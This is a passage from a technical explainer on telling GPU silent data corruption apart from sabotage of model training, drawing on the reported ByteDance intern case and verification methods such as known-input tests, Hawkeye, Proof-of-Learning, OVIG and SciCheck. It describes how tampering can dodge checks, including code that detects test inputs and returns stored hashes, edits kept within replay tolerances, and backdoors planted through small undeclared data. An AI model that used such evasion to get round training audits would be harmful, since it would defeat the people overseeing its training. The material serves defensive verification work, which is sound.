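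According to the colleagues, the search ended when someone examined the software instead of the symptoms. On 30 July, a team member found altered data-loading code in one machine's software image, the package of libraries and system files in which a job runs. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in. The intern told his manager that he had wanted to study the code, and nobody pursued the matter further that day. The next day, another colleague found a collection of scripts in the intern's personal directory, and the team began matching them to the failures of the previous months.

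### Chips that return wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result with no sign of an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Ma and colleagues (2025), attributes most cases in large training runs to latent defects, which cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, heavy training workloads can activate such defects in chips that would probably pass the manufacturer's tests.

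The harm an error does depends partly on which bit it changes. If the last bit of a BF16 value near 0.001 flips, the value changes by less than 1%, which is hard to tell from rounding. If the top exponent bit flips, the value becomes about $3 \times 10^{35}$, and the next few operations will probably overflow.

The best-known rates of silent corruption come from two older training efforts. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs and attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, which was 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). That is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The true rate of corruption was probably higher, because this figure leaves out any corruption that didn't stop the job or that nobody recognised. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

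In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google also explained how it found the bad machines. Its training system was fully deterministic, so engineers could replay a computation and isolate the machine whose answer was wrong. Google also tested idle machines and kept spares ready to take over.

Ma and colleagues used the same principle to study real faulty hardware. They trained language models on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service, using deterministic execution so that rounding could not explain a difference. They compared individual parts of the network, single optimizer steps and longer stretches of training, and kept the two sets of machines synchronised so that early errors would not contaminate later measurements.

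The effects varied from machine to machine. Most errors in the intermediate results and gradients were small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and some runs had spikes in the loss. Rounding alone can also change the final weights, so in a nondeterministic run they are weak evidence of whether a chip was faulty.

Experiments with artificial faults show the symptoms more clearly. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected intermittent faults into the pretraining of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults spread NaNs, the "not a number" values that invalid arithmetic produces. Others caused brief spikes in the loss or the gradient, or a lasting shift in the weights. They also built a detector for harmful updates, and recomputing the latest step whenever it flagged one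 largely repaired the damage, because an intermittent fault probably won't recur when the step is recomputed.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that lasting deviations from forward-pass errors came from faults in calculating queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly attention links one token to another. In the backward pass, a fault's location mattered much less than the exponents of the gradients. Their protections, which include recomputing the query and key path, kept two small models close to fault-free training and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

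Real defects also leave patterns within the output. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours. The faults often changed several bits at once, and the wrong values lined up with warps, groups of threads that a GPU runs together. An investigator who saves the wrong output, not just the loss, can look for this pattern. Finding it would point to a chip fault rather than tampering, although someone who knew the hardware could imitate it.

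### Where the signatures overlap

Errors caused by a faulty chip should stay with that machine and stop when the job moves to another one. If the code was altered, the errors should recur at the same step on any machine that runs the same job or software image.

The failure rate gives a rough first check. Meta's figures imply more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 800, roughly the scale that Z Finance describes, would stop about every two and a half days. The video project's alleged early failures, one every day or two, would hardly have stood out. Failures every two or three hours would be 20 to 30 times the expected rate.

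Independent chip faults across the cluster are an even poorer explanation. At Meta's rate, 800 GPUs would have about a one-in-three chance of a single corruption-related interruption in two months. But one defective machine can fail repeatedly, so an investigator would next check whether the incidents keep starting on the same machine. If each of 100 machines were equally likely to fail first, the chance that three separate incidents all began on the same one would be 1 in 10,000.

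Linking a problem to one machine does not prove a chip fault, because somebody may have altered the software only on that machine. The colleagues found the altered data-loading code in one machine's software image. Tampered code can also act at random, so that a replay will usually look clean, or depend on the clock, so that no two replays agree. The alleged damage to the text model was tied to a weights file, so it would have affected any machine that loaded the file, whatever its software image. The colleagues also allege that checkpoints carried a hidden way to log in that set off later attacks. Reinstalling the software and then loading such a checkpoint would let the attacker back in.

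Chip faults break the pattern too. A permanent defect can produce the same wrong bits every time, so a replay on the same machine matches the original even though both are wrong. A defect that appears only under heavy load seems to follow the job, because light tests never trigger it. In a job spread over many machines, the program averages the gradients from all of them at each step, so one bad value reaches every copy of the model within a step. The next checkpoint saves the damage, and healthy machines that resume from it will have the same trouble.

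An ordinary library bug or an undeclared update follows the software image from machine to machine, just as sabotage does. Swapping machines can show that the cause lies in the software, but somebody still has to read the code to tell which of the three it is.

### Testing machines and software separately

To separate these causes, the investigator can run the same steps on the suspect machine and a known healthy one, testing both the suspect software image and a clean one on each. All four runs start from the same complete checkpoint, saved before the trouble began, and use the same batches. The healthy machine needs the same GPU model, and the clean image needs the same software versions, rebuilt from official releases, or harmless rounding differences will look like failures. The investigator can compare every bit if the setup is deterministic; otherwise, only large symptoms such as NaNs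 or loss spikes are useful.

| Where the trouble appears | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| On the suspect machine, with either image | A chip fault, or tampering outside the image, for example in the driver |
| With the suspect image, on either machine | Altered code, a bug or an undeclared update |
| Only with the suspect image on the suspect machine | Code written to act on that machine, or a defect that only that image's kernels trigger |
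| In all four tests | A damaged checkpoint, weight file or dataset, or a flaw common to both images or both machines |
| In none of them | An intermittent fault, code that acts rarely, or a cause that needs the full job |

The last row is the most frustrating, and it matches Z Finance's description of a machine that went wrong in the cluster but passed its tests alone. Instead of testing it alone again, engineers can replace it with a spare in the real job and give it equally heavy work elsewhere. They should first move the machine with its software untouched, and reinstall the software only in a second test. Doing both at once might fix the problem without showing which change fixed it, as happened with the image project's fresh download.

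A clean test also has to last long enough. If failures occur at random, on average once every $T$ hours, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-t/T}$. To bring that below 5%, the test must run for

$$t = T \ln 20 \approx 3T$$

When a job fails every two or three hours, six to nine hours without a failure are good evidence that a change has fixed the problem. When it fails every day or two, equally good evidence takes three to six days. ifeng Tech reports that the ByteDance team had this difficulty and could rarely be sure they had solved the problem, even when training recovered after a change.

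Swapping the machine can shift the odds between a chip fault and altered code a lot, but how much depends on how often trouble from a chip fault persists after the swap and how often trouble from altered code stops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip fault starts out twice as likely as altered code, and that the trouble would persist on a new machine with the same image 5% of the time after a chip fault and 80% of the time after altered code. If the trouble persists, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of altered code. If it stops, they become 9.5 to 1 in favour of a chip fault. Now suppose that a saboteur would probably have altered only one machine, so trouble from altered code would persist after the swap just 30% of the time. If the trouble stops, the odds in favour of a chip fault are then only about 2.7 to 1, which is too weak to settle on a chip fault without inspecting the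 old machine's software.

Two checks that take less work can supplement the swaps. A known-input test, which runs a fixed calculation with a recorded answer, can show whether a machine computes what its declared hardware and software should. Comparing hashes of the software image with those of a trusted build can show whether anyone has changed the image's files.

### Logs and access records

Some of the most useful evidence is lost unless the training system saves it during the run. Each machine should record its own loss and gradient size before they are averaged, because averaging leaves every machine with the same damaged value. The scheduler's records show which machines ran which jobs. Hardware error counts and temperatures can help support a chip fault as the explanation, although the hardware by definition doesn't report a silent error directly.

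When a process disappears, investigators can often use the operating system's records to tell whether it crashed or someone killed it. Linux also kills processes that exhaust the machine's memory, but it normally logs this. Audit logging, if switched on, can record which account sent a kill command. Such records would have made the colleagues' allegation about killed processes much easier to check.

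An investigator can't rely entirely on logs that the suspect software writes. Z Finance describes altered code that sent normal-looking values to the monitoring dashboard, and the colleagues allege that an installation script restored the modification times, owners and permissions of the files it replaced. A replaced file would still look unmodified if the investigator checked only its date, but its hash would have changed. Restoring the old dates is also some evidence of intent, since an engineer who merely forgets to declare an update has little reason to hide it.

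Access records narrow down who could have made a change. In a separate Beijing case, they were enough to identify an engineer who deleted another department's files and disrupted about 89 terabytes of data. Operations staff noticed the problem, traced the command to his computer and stopped it after more than 17 hours, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. Because the deletion was still running when staff traced it, they didn't have to consider whether a faulty chip was the cause.

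At ByteDance, the login record showed only that the intern had the opportunity, and he had an innocent explanation. The scripts in his directory made the case much stronger because, according to the colleagues, they matched particular failures. The team could have strengthened it further by running each script on a clean machine to check that it produced the same failure. Login records also identify accounts rather than people, so their value as evidence depends on how well the company restricts who can log in. An industry insider quoted in Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* criticised the company for failing to separate permissions properly.

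The colleagues also allege that the intern belonged to the troubleshooting group, attended its meetings and adjusted his code as the search progressed. If so, when a symptom vanished after a meeting, the group might have thought it had fixed the problem. Once sabotage is a serious possibility, a small group outside the project should copy the affected machines' disks and logs before anyone reinstalls the machines, and should plan its tests without telling the project team.

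## Known-input tests: identifying the hardware and software behind a result

Encryption equipment has long posed a similar problem, because a faulty device still produces output that looks random, so nobody can spot the error by looking. By 1994 NIST, the US standards institute, required self-testing of cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that do the encrypting. Under a later version of the standard, a module must pass a known-answer test whenever it powers up. For example, it might encrypt a fixed message with a fixed key and compare the result with a stored correct answer. Mozilla's *VE 09*, a checklist of these requirements, covers every cryptographic function and adds that operators must be able to start the tests on demand.

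The stored answers must come from outside the module, or any errors it makes could be stored as correct answers. NIST publishes inputs and correct outputs for AES, the standard encryption algorithm. Android's developers generated most of their answers with separate programs that they already trusted. The developers test only one key size per algorithm, so they would miss a fault that affected only another key size.

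### A known-input test for training

To apply the idea to training, the investigator needs a complete checkpoint, a fixed batch of examples, and hashes of the correct loss, gradients and updated weights from one training step. The suspect machine loads the checkpoint, runs the step on the same batch and hashes its own results for comparison. If the loss differs, the problem lies in the forward pass or earlier. If the loss matches but the gradients differ, the problem probably lies in the backward pass. If only the updated weights differ, it lies in the optimizer.

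The loss is a weak check because it is a single rounded number, and two slightly different forward passes can produce the same value. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests hashing the last layer's output at the end of a long text, because that output depends on nearly all the arithmetic before it.

The step also has to be deterministic, because otherwise the test has many correct answers. Before recording anything, the investigator should run the step several times on the reference machine and replace any kernel whose results vary.

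*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a test like this that the company uses in production. ByteDance runs it when the loss becomes NaN and the standard GPU and network checks find nothing. Each machine builds a model with the same structure as the one in training, loads preset weights and runs one step on a fixed input. ByteDance compares the outputs bit for bit and removes any machine whose output is wrong. The company needs this check because NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of silent corruption in ByteDance's clusters.

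### How Hawkeye works out a chip's rounding rules

A stored hash can check the result for only one input. To check any other input, the investigator needs a trusted machine of the same kind or an exact model of the chip's arithmetic. Hawkeye (Badash et al., March 2026) provides such a model for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. It runs on an ordinary CPU and computes the exact bits that a GPU's tensor cores, its circuits for multiplying matrices, would return.

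NVIDIA does not fully document how tensor cores round, so Badash and colleagues inferred the rules from the cores' outputs. They had the tensor cores multiply 16-by-16 blocks of numbers and add the result to a running total, so each output was the sum of 16 products and the earlier total. Before adding, the chip lines up all the terms with the largest one and drops any digits too small to fit. The researchers set most of the inputs to zero and chose the rest so that the answer depended on one detail of the arithmetic.

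To measure internal precision, for example, they made two products cancel and added a tiny third one:

$$(1 \times 1) + (1 \times -1) + (2^{-13} \times 2^{-12}) = 2^{-25}$$

The A100, from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, keeps 24 binary places below the leading digit of the largest term. The largest term here is 1, so the third product is too small to fit and the chip returns 0. The H100, from the later Hopper generation, keeps 25 places and returns the correct $2^{-25}$. This one sum is therefore enough to tell the two chips apart, provided that the program runs it on the tensor cores in a single operation. (Some researchers also count the leading digit, which is why *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) gives 25 and 26 bits for the same two chips.)

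Similar sums revealed other rules on Ampere:

| Property tested | Terms added | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding when lining up terms | $1 - 1 + 0.75 \times 2^{-24}$ | $0$ | The chip drops extra digits, where rounding to the nearest value would give $2^{-24}$ |
| Normalisation | $2.25 - 2.25 + 2^{-24}$ | $2^{-24}$ | The chip does not rescale products before adding them |
| Rounding of the final result | $2.25 \times 2^{24} + 3$ | $2.25 \times 2^{24}$ | The chip drops extra digits again, where rounding to the nearest value would add 4 |

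Normalisation rewrites a number to have exactly one digit before the point, which in binary turns 2.25 into $1.125 \times 2^1$. If the chip did this, it would line up the other terms with $2^1$ instead of 1, and $2^{-24}$ would be too small to be kept. It was not lost, so the chip adds the products without normalising them.

Another test used subnormal numbers, the values closest to zero, which floating-point formats store with fewer significant digits. When the chip multiplies a subnormal number by an ordinary one, it carries the reduced precision into the sum.

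To find the order of addition, Badash and colleagues filled part of the sum with large numbers of size $2^{20}$ that cancelled each other, and the rest with tiny numbers of size $2^{-20}$. If the chip adds the large numbers by themselves first, they cancel and the answer is the same as if they had all been zero. If it adds them together with some of the tiny numbers, those tiny numbers are lost and the answer changes. The researchers tried every grouping. On Ampere, the only group of large numbers that didn't change the answer was the running total and the first eight products, so the chip must add those nine terms first and the other eight products afterwards. Hopper adds all 17 terms at once.

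From these rules they built CPU simulators covering Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace (the generation of the L40S) and the number formats FP16, BF16 and FP8. The simulators matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random block multiplications and also reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Simulating one of these large multiplications took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, roughly 100,000 times as long as an A100 needs at peak speed. The simulators are therefore fast enough for spot checks but far too slow to repeat a whole run.

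The investigator has to know which GPU did the original work, since each generation needs its own simulator. But the GPU model does not determine the result by itself, as the earlier example in which an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0 shows. The inputs were two FP16 vectors:

$$(65504,\ 1,\ -65504,\ 1) \cdot (1,\ 0.001,\ 1,\ 0.001) \approx 0.002$$

Badash and colleagues found that Ada Lovelace follows the same rules as Ampere, and Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, independently found that the two GPUs' tensor cores behave identically in FP16. By those rules, both should return 0. The leading binary digit of 65504 stands for $2^{15}$, so the smallest amount that survives is $2^{15-24} = 2^{-9}$, about 0.00195, and each 0.001 is lost. The A100's answer probably came from a kernel that added the terms in a different order, for example by cancelling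 the two large products first. A wrong answer on a known input can therefore come from the software as easily as from the chip.

Hawkeye does not cover attention, convolutions (an operation common in image models) or training spread over many machines. Cankaya went further and emulated the complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a CPU, matching every value from the A100. This required an exact account of how each kernel orders its sums and where the program rounds to BF16, as well as tables of the A100's approximations to functions such as the exponential, one of which takes up 4 gigabytes. The emulator does not cover the backward pass or the optimizer, so the investigator still needs a trusted GPU for a full training step.

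### Which settings leave a trace

Cankaya also measured which setup changes alter a model's output. Repeated runs matched bit for bit, even without a deterministic mode, when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were fixed. The only exceptions came from kernels that used atomic adds. Many setup changes shifted the output in a repeatable way, so an investigator can use the rounding errors as a fingerprint of the setup.

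The fingerprint is much fainter when the investigator lacks the original type of GPU, because changing the GPU also changes the output. To see what remains detectable, Cankaya compared two distances:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\lVert y_{\text{claimed}} - y_{\text{replayed}} \rVert}{\Delta_{\text{hardware}}}$$

The ratio is the distance between outputs computed with different settings on different GPU types, divided by the average distance when only the GPU type differs. A ratio near 1 means that changing the settings adds little to the distance the hardware difference already causes. The table gives one ratio for reading a prompt and one for generating text, both using A100s and H100s.

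| Setting changed | Detectable on the same GPU model? | Detectable on a different GPU model? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention algorithm | Yes | Yes (10.5 and 5.0) |
| Method of compressing weights to 4 bits | Yes | Yes (26.7 and 21.0) |
| Kernel for the same compressed weights | Yes | No (0.99 and 0.95) |
| Batch size | Usually, but not when reading prompts above about 4,000 tokens | No (1.08 and 1.03) |
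| Number of GPUs that share each layer | Yes | No (0.90, reading only) |
| Number of GPUs, each holding whole layers | No | No |

Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from version 12.8 to 12.9 left the A100's results unchanged, but updating from 11.8 to 12.1 shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The number of other texts in a batch affected the result, but their content never did. Batch-invariant kernels would remove the effect of batch size too, so a developer who uses them to make training easier to repeat may also make it harder to detect an undeclared change of batch size.

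These fingerprints do not identify individual chips. A100s rented from two cloud companies gave identical results, and the H100 and H200 matched each other. A saboteur could therefore move a job to another machine of the same kind without changing the result. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* uses a different kind of hardware fingerprint and reports recognising individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

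Someone who sees only a model's text can also run a known-input test. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) set up 30 combinations of serving program, attention kernel and GPU type, recorded each one's answers to thousands of prompts, and trained classifiers to recognise the components. For a prompt asking whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, one model's probability of answering yes ranged from 0.38 to 0.56 across three setups.

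When the model always chose the most probable token, the classifiers identified every component correctly, and for one model 113 prompts were enough. When it sampled at random, average accuracy fell to between 46% and 80%, depending on the component and the amount of randomness, compared with 17% to 33% for guessing. The classifiers can only pick from setups in their training data, so they would label a doctored library as the known setup it most resembles.

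### Combining the test with a replayed step

A known-input test shows how a machine computes now, but it cannot show whether an earlier run used the declared data. To check the data, the investigator also replays a recorded training step and compares the result with the record. The table assumes that both checks are deterministic and run on the suspect machine with its current software. The correct answer for the known-input test comes from an independent machine with the declared setup.

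| | Replayed step matches the record | Replayed step does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Known-input test matches** | The run probably followed the recipe at this step. Tampering is still possible at other steps, in the declared data or in code that neither check exposes. | Altered data, weights or records, an undeclared setup that somebody has since reversed, or an intermittent fault. Ordinary nondeterminism is possible if the original run was not deterministic. |
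| **Known-input test does not match** | An undeclared setup, a permanent chip fault or altered code, present both during the run and now. | A setup that changed after the run, a fault that is active now, or altered code that acts inconsistently. |

The top-right cell raises the most suspicion of tampering, but a faulty chip can still pass the test. In the earlier example with a tightly controlled setup and clean logs, a fault was about twice as likely as tampering. Suppose the test catches 70% of faulty chips, as NVIDIA's tool did at ByteDance, and this kind of tampering never causes a failure. A pass then lowers the odds of a fault versus tampering from 2:1 to 0.6:1, making tampering slightly more likely. The test may well catch fewer faulty chips, because some defects appear only under the heavy load of real training, as *LLM-PRISM* warns. Running the test in the middle of a demanding job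 would help expose them.

In the bottom-left cell, the machine reproduces its earlier result, but that result does not match the reference. The investigator can compare the result with references for other GPU models and software versions. A match with one of these suggests an undeclared change, such as an older library. If none matches, running the machine's software on another machine of the same model helps distinguish a chip fault from altered code.

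When both checks fail, the first step is to repeat the known-input test. If the answers vary, the cause may be an intermittent fault or a kernel wrongly assumed to be deterministic. The same wrong answer each time points to a lasting difference in the setup.

ByteDance runs similar checks, starting with the most convenient. If its fixed-input test finds no bad machine, the company restarts the job, then undoes recent code changes, and replays the job on groups of machines only if the trouble continues. With 24 machines, it first replays the job on six groups of four consecutively numbered machines to find the group that fails. It then repeats the replay with six new groups, each containing every sixth machine. If machines 12 to 15 fail the first time and machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fail the second time, machine 13 is faulty. The method works if only one machine is faulty and the fault recurs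 during the replay. Across 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures required the replay. The procedure is designed to get training going again, so if undoing code changes fixes the problem, that shows the code was at fault but not whether somebody broke it on purpose.

### How a known-input test can mislead

A test covers only the code it runs, and small changes in the input can cause a library to choose different kernels. Cankaya compared two NVIDIA libraries on an L40 GPU. In one of the network's multiplications, 37.3% of the values differed for a 256-token text, but none differed for an 8,000-token text. A test that used only the long text and checked only that multiplication would have missed the change of library. The test should therefore use a batch of the same shape as the real training batches and divide the work among GPUs in the same way.

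Another weakness of crafted inputs like Hawkeye's, Khattak and Mikaitis point out, is that they reveal only the features somebody thought to test. To find others, the two researchers compared their models with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs, but a user later reported a mismatch involving extremely small numbers. Testing cannot cover every input, because even 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers have about $10^{77}$ possible combinations of values.

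An attacker who knows the test can write code that recognises a fixed input and then returns the stored hash, or switches to the unaltered kernel until the test is over. The investigator can prevent the code from returning a stored hash by choosing new, secret inputs only after taking control of the suspect system. Switching kernels is harder if the inputs look like ordinary training batches and arrive during a normal job. Neither measure reliably catches code that acts only on certain dates or step numbers, so the investigator still has to read the code and replay steps from the suspect run.

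Fresh inputs have no stored answer, so a second machine has to compute one. The investigator may not fully trust that machine either, especially if it has to be the same type as the suspect machine and is supplied by the same owner. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use by turning noise* proposes giving the second machine only the inputs and comparing the results elsewhere, so that it cannot produce a false match by copying the claimed output.

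This protection fails if both machines run the same altered code. Similarly, if the reference hash was recorded on a compromised system, machines with the same compromise will pass the test and every clean machine will fail. The reference should therefore come from at least two machines with different administrators, running software built separately from official releases. A CPU simulator such as Hawkeye can also check the matrix multiplications without using the GPU's driver or kernels. If the references disagree, the investigator has to explain why before using any of them to judge the suspect machine.

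## Replay within a tolerance: from Proof-of-Learning to SciCheck

Without deterministic kernels, an honest replay of a training step rarely matches the record exactly, so the investigator has to accept a close match, and it is hard to decide how close it must be. Researchers first worked on this problem to settle a different kind of dispute, over who had trained a model.

### Proof-of-Learning

Someone who steals a model's weights can claim to have trained the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers keep a log as evidence. The log holds the weights after every $k$ steps, the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes a timestamped signature, so that nobody else can claim to have had the log first.

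The verifier first tests statistically whether the initial weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. For each pass through the data, it then picks the intervals in which the weights moved furthest, because Jia and colleagues expected fabricated parts of the log to contain unusually large weight changes. For each chosen interval, it loads the logged starting weights, repeats the $k$ training steps on the logged batches and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the logged weights at the end. The log fails if that distance exceeds a tolerance $\delta$ in any of these intervals.

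The intervals have to be short because rounding differences grow. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and divided every distance by $d_{\text{ref}}$, the average distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Repeating a single step produced a model about 0.001 $d_{\text{ref}}$ from the logged one. Repeating the whole run with the same initial weights and batches produced a model about 0.96 $d_{\text{ref}}$ away, much like the language-model reruns by Chang and colleagues. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the whole-run distance to about 0.57 $d_{\text{ref}}$, but they did not help with the larger ResNet-50.

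If $\varepsilon(t)$ is the distance that an honest replay of the interval starting at step $t$ ends from the log, the tolerance has to satisfy

$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

For single steps, the upper limit is about a thousand times the lower one. For the whole run, there is almost nothing between them.

Shorter intervals need more storage. The ResNet-20 run made 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps in each. Saving one checkpoint per pass, which many developers do anyway, kept the error well below 1. But a verifier who checks one interval per pass would then have to repeat the entire run. If the trainer saves every 39 steps, a verifier checking one interval per pass repeats only a tenth of the run, but the trainer has to store 2,000 checkpoints instead of 200.

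### Training transcripts

Later work showed that a trainer could pass checks of this kind with less computation than honest training requires. In response, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud designed further tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They also asked what data had produced the model, which is a harder question. In their scheme, the trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. A hash of the dataset determines the seed for the initial weights and the data order, so changing one example changes both.

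Replaying every segment would take as much computation as training, so they added a test that needs less. For a while after training on an example, a language model predicts it better than comparable text it has not seen. The verifier can therefore check whether the loss on a segment's declared examples drops in the checkpoint saved right after that segment. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the original run's computation. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, this was enough to detect when a trainer had skipped even a small part of the declared data.

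The test is much worse at finding undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which examples to try. The test can miss a small addition, such as one that plants a backdoor. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) criticise memorisation tests for this reason and instead combine a fingerprint of each update with occasional exact replay.

When a segment fails its replay, Choi and colleagues suggest retraining it several more times. If the retrained versions are close to each other but far from the recorded one, the record is suspect. If they are as far from each other as from the recorded one, the tolerance was probably too tight.

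### How tight a tolerance can be

The upper limit in Proof-of-Learning suits ownership disputes, where the verifier needs to tell unrelated runs apart. It is far too high for detecting tampering, because a saboteur may need to change the weights only slightly. Jia and colleagues suggested the average size of a few training updates as a rough value for $\delta$, which would still let a dishonest trainer shift a checkpoint by about one ordinary step. A lower tolerance allows less tampering but rejects more honest runs.

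A verifier can set the tolerance by calculating the worst rounding error that the arithmetic standard allows, or by measuring the errors of honest executions on different chips. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for running models rather than training them. For transformers, the usual design for language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case. Attacks designed to stay within the worst-case limits succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8-billion-parameter language model. None succeeded against limits based on measured errors, even after the researchers tripled those limits. A worst-case limit would probably be looser still for training, because rounding errors carry over from each step to the next.

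The choice of what to measure also matters. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) replay an interval, then compute gradients on the same batch at the replayed end weights and at the recorded ones. They compare the two gradients number by number and check the whole spread of differences, since an average could hide a large change to a few numbers. They measured the differences between honest runs on ten GPU models, including one from AMD. Over 3,000 honest steps in each of several setups, at most 0.433% fell outside the measured limits. For the attack tests they tripled the limits, and no honest interval failed.

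They also tested an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change particular predictions without exceeding them. The table shows how often this worked on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, when the verifier compared either weights or gradients.

| Steps in each replayed interval | Attacks that succeeded against a limit on weight distance | Attacks that succeeded against limits on gradient differences |
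|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Honest replays drift further apart over longer intervals, so the tolerance on weight distance has to grow with interval length until it eventually lets the attack through. For an image classifier, 60% of attacks succeeded against the weight limit even with one-step intervals. The gradient results are impressive, but Su and colleagues did not consider attacks on the optimizer's saved state. The limits also depend somewhat on the data. Limits measured on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on a general instruction dataset.

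### SciCheck's statistics and committed segments

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) combines statistics on every step, which take little compute, with replays of a few segments. It is designed for scientists who check each other's models. A scientist experiments freely, then posts a blueprint to a shared ledger before starting a run that needs checking. The blueprint gives the data, network design, settings and procedure. The verifier trains a reference model from the same blueprint, using 30% of the scientist's data but the same number of steps. Comparing the two runs' final weights would be useless because they start from different random weights.

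Both sides record a snapshot after every batch. It contains 15 or 16 numbers, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the size of the weights. A statistical judge uses the verifier's snapshots to assess the scientist's in three ways:

- A small neural network, trained on the verifier's snapshots, scores how unusual each step looks. The run fails if more than 30% of its steps score above a level that only 1% of the verifier's own validation steps exceeded.
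- The effective signal, which measures how far the numbers in a gradient share a direction, must average at least 40% of the verifier's.
- No more than 5% of the snapshots may be near-copies of those from one pass earlier.

The scientist also divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves the starting checkpoint, the list of batches, and the final weights for each segment. After each pass through the data, the scientist combines hashes of these files in pairs until one hash remains (a structure called a Merkle tree) and posts it to the ledger. This commits the scientist to the files before anyone knows which ones the verifier will request. A random draw then selects segments to check, ten per run in the experiments, and the scientist can delete the files for the others.

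To check a segment, the verifier loads its starting weights $w$, repeats the 50 steps to reach $\hat w$, and compares the result with the committed end weights $w'$:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat w - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat w - w \rVert}$$

The numerator is the distance between the replayed end weights and the committed end weights, and the denominator is how far the replay moved from the start. If the replay moves the weights by 2 units and finishes 0.02 units from the committed end, the error ratio is 0.01. If the scientist did no training and committed the same weights for the start and the end, then $w' = w$ and the ratio is exactly 1. The run fails if the error ratio of any checked segment reaches the tolerance.

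Choi and colleagues also scaled their replay errors by how far the weights moved within a segment. This is stricter than scaling by the distance between independent models, because weights normally move much less in 50 steps than over a whole run. The allowed distance also shrinks when training slows and the weights barely move.

### Results on three small networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested a fully connected network (MLP) on particle-physics data, a convolutional network (CNN) on pictures of cats and dogs, and an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input, on handwritten digits. The largest model had about 500,000 parameters. Some dishonest runs flipped the sign of randomly chosen gradient entries at every step. Others trained on corrupted labels or, for the autoencoder, inverted images. In the rest, the scientist skipped the last part of training and fabricated the record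 for it. Each attack affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradient entries, examples or steps, depending on the attack.

The experiments used 2,700 runs by honest and dishonest scientists, of which 1,620 belonged to the main experiment:

| Result in the main experiment | MLP | CNN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Sign-flipped or mislabelled runs accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
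| Runs with 10% fabricated accepted | 37.8% | 46.7% | 31.1% |
| Runs with 30% fabricated accepted | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Runs with 50% fabricated accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

F1 combines precision $P$, the share of rejected runs that were dishonest, with recall $R$, the share of dishonest runs that the system rejected:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect F1 score is 1. Each calculation used 5 dishonest runs and 15 honest ones, so a verifier who rejected every run would score 0.40.

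The mixture also makes the system look better than it would where cheating is rare. If 1% of submitted CNN runs were dishonest, then at the measured error rates only about 18% of rejected runs would be dishonest, and the rest would be false alarms. A rejection would be a good reason to replay more segments, but weak grounds for an accusation.

Replaying segments accounted for nearly all of the detection. On the MLP and autoencoder, replay alone did as well as the full system, and on the CNN it did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.922. The judge's neural network rejected almost nothing at the main experiment's settings, and the check for near-copies never caught a run.

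### What gradient statistics can detect

The effective signal is the most useful part of the judge, and simple algebra explains what it detects. Let a gradient's entries have mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\eta = \frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The denominator equals the average of the squared entries, so flipping signs leaves it unchanged. The mean does change. If an attacker flips each entry with probability $s$, an entry $g$ becomes on average $(1-s)g - sg = (1-2s)g$. The mean therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-2s$, and the effective signal by the square of that:

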